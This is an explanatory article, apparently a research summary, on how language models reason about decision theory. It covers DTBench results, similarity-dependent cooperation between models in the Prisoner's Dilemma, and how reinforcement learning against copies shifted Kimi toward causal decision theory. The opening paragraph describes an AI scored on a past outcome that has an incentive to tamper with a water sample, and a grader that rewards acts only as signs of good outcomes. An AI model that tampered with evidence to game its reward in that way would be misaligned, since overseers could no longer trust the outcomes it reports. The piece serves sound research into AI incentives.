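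Scoring an AI on an objective about the past involves a trade-off. If the score depends on a test of the water, the AI has a reason to tamper with the sample if it can. Scoring only the act removes that reason, but the AI's incentives then depend on how the overseer estimates the past from the act. An automated grader that has learned to predict good outcomes from transcripts would probably be an evidential decision theory (EDT) overseer by default, because it learns which acts go with good outcomes. It might therefore reward audits as signs of clean water even if nobody intended it to.

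Oesterheld's proof covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and a decision theory, so it doesn't show which decision theory training will produce.

### What language models say

Language models are trained on philosophers' arguments about Newcomb's problem before reinforcement learning begins, so their views on it may come as much from that text as from rewards. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions for testing how models reason about such problems. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and measure understanding. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box.

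The early work found that more capable models tended to favour EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. One possible explanation is that better reasoning leads to EDT. Another, suggested in *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal check of several models, is that the models absorbed the views of people who write about decision theory online, including users of the forum LessWrong.

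Preferring the answers that DTBench labels EDT also differs somewhat from preferring EDT itself. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) as their preferred theory in 100 out of 100 samples. EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box, but an FDT agent at the water plant would see no reason to publish an audit just because careful programs tend to publish them.

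Emery Cooper, who helped check the benchmark's questions, examined the 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, excluding those that also tested something else. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT wouldn't explain those disagreements. One of the 13 resembles a version of the smoking-lesion problem in which both theories recommend smoking, given the tickle defence. Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking. Even sophisticated evidentialists reject this kind of news management, though a single question is weak evidence.

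Some of the questions Cooper set aside show how hard attitudes are to measure. In one, an AI assistant notices that a user's program will produce an agent that behaves more like a causalist than an evidentialist. Opus said all four times that the assistant didn't have to warn the user. The benchmark counts this as a CDT answer, but Opus may simply have thought the warning was unnecessary.

### What they do when the other player is similar

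Kundu and colleagues tested choices as well as opinions by having nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times.

When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, but never cooperated at higher levels.

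In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff, which suggests that kindness wasn't the main motive. As similarity rose, they increasingly argued that a similar player would choose as they did. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. A model that treats the score this way should cooperate above 50% if it expects a dissimilar player to defect, and above 75% if it expects a dissimilar player to do the opposite of whatever it does.

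But some models cooperated even when the similarity score was uninformative. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Evidential reasoning doesn't justify this, because matching coin tosses are no evidence of matching decisions.

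The models also overestimated how similar they were to one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, their answers rarely agreed, so they almost always defected when told the true rate of agreement. When they instead judged similarity from another model's answers and explanations, they gave high scores and cooperated much more. An AI that overestimated its similarity to last year's program in the same way would also overestimate how much it could infer about last year's water from its own choice.

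### Training against copies

The Kimi experiment tested whether reinforcement learning can change both a model's choices and its opinions. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, on 32 stories in which it played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs just described. In one story, two copies of the model each ran a market stall, and each had to decide whether to hold or cut its prices.

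For each story, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the other 15. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating answer is paired with seven others that cooperate and eight that defect, so it scores (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defecting answer is paired with eight that cooperate and seven that defect, so it scores 16/15, or about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training strengthens defection. Training keeps strengthening defection as it spreads, even though the average falls towards 0 and every answer would score 1 if they all cooperated. Bell and colleagues' learner loses half its reward in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

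The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory in general. It became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi never said that cooperating with a copy was irrational before training, but it said so in 18 of 20 samples afterwards. This new opinion depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, Kimi said no in all 20 samples, both before and after training.

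The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't expect developers to train models on anything so close to the twin dilemma. They think other training with several agents could push models in the same direction, perhaps much more weakly, and that developers might easily reverse the effect.

None of these experiments rewarded a model for something that had already happened, but the scoring method suggests how training could affect such cases. Suppose the reward for the water plant's AI depends on what last year's copy did. If the training software samples the copy's choice separately from the AI's answer, the AI will probably learn to treat that choice as settled. If the software instead uses the AI's answer as the copy's choice too, the highest-scoring answers will be those that work best when both the AI and the copy give them. The AI would then learn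 to choose as if it were also deciding what the copy had done last year.
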